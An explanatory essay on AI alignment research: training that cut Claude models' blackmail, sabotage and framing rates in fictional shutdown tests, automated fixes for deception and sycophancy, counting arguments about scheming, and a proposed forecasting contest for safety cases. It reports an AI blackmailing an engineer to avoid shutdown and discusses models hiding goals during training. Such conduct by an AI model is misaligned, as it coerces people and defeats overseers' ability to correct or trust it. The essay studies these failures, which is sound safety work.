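Anthropic has used explanations to repair a model. In one of its fictional test scenarios, an AI agent reads in company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes: rewards that accidentally encouraged such behavior, a side effect of training for other abilities, and a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation the model might have relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction.

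The researchers came to favor the third explanation, that the model had learned bad expectations from stories. If so, training on better stories should help. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on fiction about AIs that behave well, none of it specifically about blackmail. With a large, carefully built collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The explanation had led the researchers to change a supposed cause, and behavior then improved in a kind of situation that the new training data did not cover.

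Another set of experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 compared ways of teaching good behavior directly. The rates are averages over three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | About 30 million | 15% |
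| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The comparison behind the drop from 15% to 3% is close to a controlled experiment, because the AI acted well in both sets of transcripts and the main difference was how much it reasoned about its values. The advice data worked as well as the largest set while using a small fraction of the text, even though the AI in it only talks to a user and never has to act. The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

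The models did differ on separate automated audits. Training on dilemmas like the test didn't improve audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The largest set of test-like dilemmas apparently contained ethical reasoning too, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. Training on situations unlike the test also seems to help.

Kutasov and colleagues had mixed success in predicting these results. They write that they expected the constitution documents to work, and they give three reasons. But several results surprised them, including how little the model gained from 30 million tokens of near-copies of the test. So did the improvement in harmlessness training after they added descriptions of tools that the model never needed. They don't know whether the stories helped because the characters were psychologically healthy or whether any stories about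 kind AIs would have worked. They acknowledge that gaps like this in their understanding limit their ability to predict how the methods will behave in new settings.

Improvements from training on a test sometimes do carry over to other situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy, by improving scores on several public benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks may explain why the improvements carried over, but nobody has a theory that a developer could have used to predict whether they would. The agents' best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight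 hours each. The agents found their methods largely by trial and error, so an effective fix is weak evidence that anyone understands the failure.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding, mostly from small and medium-sized models that are now old, that some training carries over and some doesn't. But it means that their best results are a poor guide to what alignment training usually achieves. Lindsey also wrote that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, but now concentrates on work that should help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a growing need to anticipate how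 training will shape alignment, which suggests that the team can't yet do this reliably.

### Counting possible schemers

Predictions would be most valuable for failures that tests are likely to miss. The standard example is scheming, in which a model has goals of its own and behaves well during training so that it can pursue them later. In a 2023 report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined one reason to expect scheming, known as a counting argument. According to this argument, almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to behave well during training, so schemers could have many different goals. A model that isn't scheming must have benign goals, of which there are far fewer. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely.

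Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, mainly because similar reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything. For example, a spam filter that receives 20 yes-or-no facts about each email can distinguish about 1.05 million different emails. After it has seen the right labels for 10,000 of them, 2^1,038,576 rules still fit, and nearly all of those rules do about as well as a coin toss on the other emails. Counting the rules would therefore lead us to expect a useless filter, but real spam filters work.

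Some people who replied agreed that the strict version of the argument, which treats every goal as equally likely, is very weak. A looser version is that many kinds of schemer would do well in training, so anyone confident that training will avoid them all needs to give a reason. Others pointed out that networks avoid overfitting today because researchers looked for and found techniques that prevent it. Before then, it was reasonable to expect overfitting, and nobody has yet found equivalent techniques for preventing scheming.

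Both sides reason from the inductive bias that lets networks generalize. One side thinks this bias favors the behavior people intend, so it expects scheming to be unlikely. The other thinks it favors whatever is simple and scores well, which might include scheming.

Singular learning theory at least identifies the quantity they would need to know, the local learning coefficient, which measures a solution's complexity. Suppose a thousand kinds of schemer and one aligned solution all fit 50,000 training examples equally well, and ignore the formula's smaller terms. If each schemer's coefficient is higher by 1, which is equivalent to pinning down two more parameters, its posterior probability is 50,000 times smaller than the aligned solution's. The aligned solution is then 50 times as probable as all the schemers combined. If each schemer's coefficient is lower by 1, the schemers together are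 50 million times as probable as the aligned solution. A small difference in complexity therefore matters much more than the number of schemers, but nobody has measured that difference or knows which kind of solution has the higher coefficient.

For now, a developer can't cite the fact that neural networks generalize well as evidence that a model isn't scheming, and critics can't show much by counting goals. Measurements of training may eventually help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. One purpose is to test the qualitative arguments that dominate discussions of how models acquire traits.

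### How much a safety case can rest on an explanation

Explanations have helped researchers choose interventions and forecast how a known failure varies from one prompt to the next. They have done much worse at predicting kinds of failure nobody had seen before, which are the most important ones to rule out in a safety case. An explanation is therefore already good enough to justify an extra test, a restriction on use or a decision not to deploy, because the only harm if it is wrong is lost time and business. It could also support a small step beyond the tested situations if it had already predicted the results of similar steps for the same model. It is not good enough to replace a test or a safeguard where one failure could be a disaster.

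A forecasting contest could change that verdict. The organizers would collect 100 narrow datasets whose effects nobody knows. Before any fine-tuning, each team would receive the base model and the data and submit sealed predictions of which datasets will cause broad misbehavior and in what kinds of situations. For each predicted failure, the team would also submit a small change to the data that should prevent it. A separate group would choose the test situations after the predictions were in. Experienced forecasters would compete as a group without using any theory, and another entry would use only the distances of Li and colleagues.

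The score should depend on how many of the harmful datasets a team finds and how many false alarms it raises, because if 20 of the 100 datasets cause broad misbehavior, a team that always predicts "no effect" is right 80% of the time. The proposed changes to the data should also work better than random changes of the same size. If a team found 18 of the 20 with only a few false alarms, and then did as well on a larger model and with reinforcement learning, its explanations would deserve substantial weight in a safety case for a model trained in similar ways. If the teams with theories did no better than the forecasters without one, developers should keep using explanations mainly to decide what to test.
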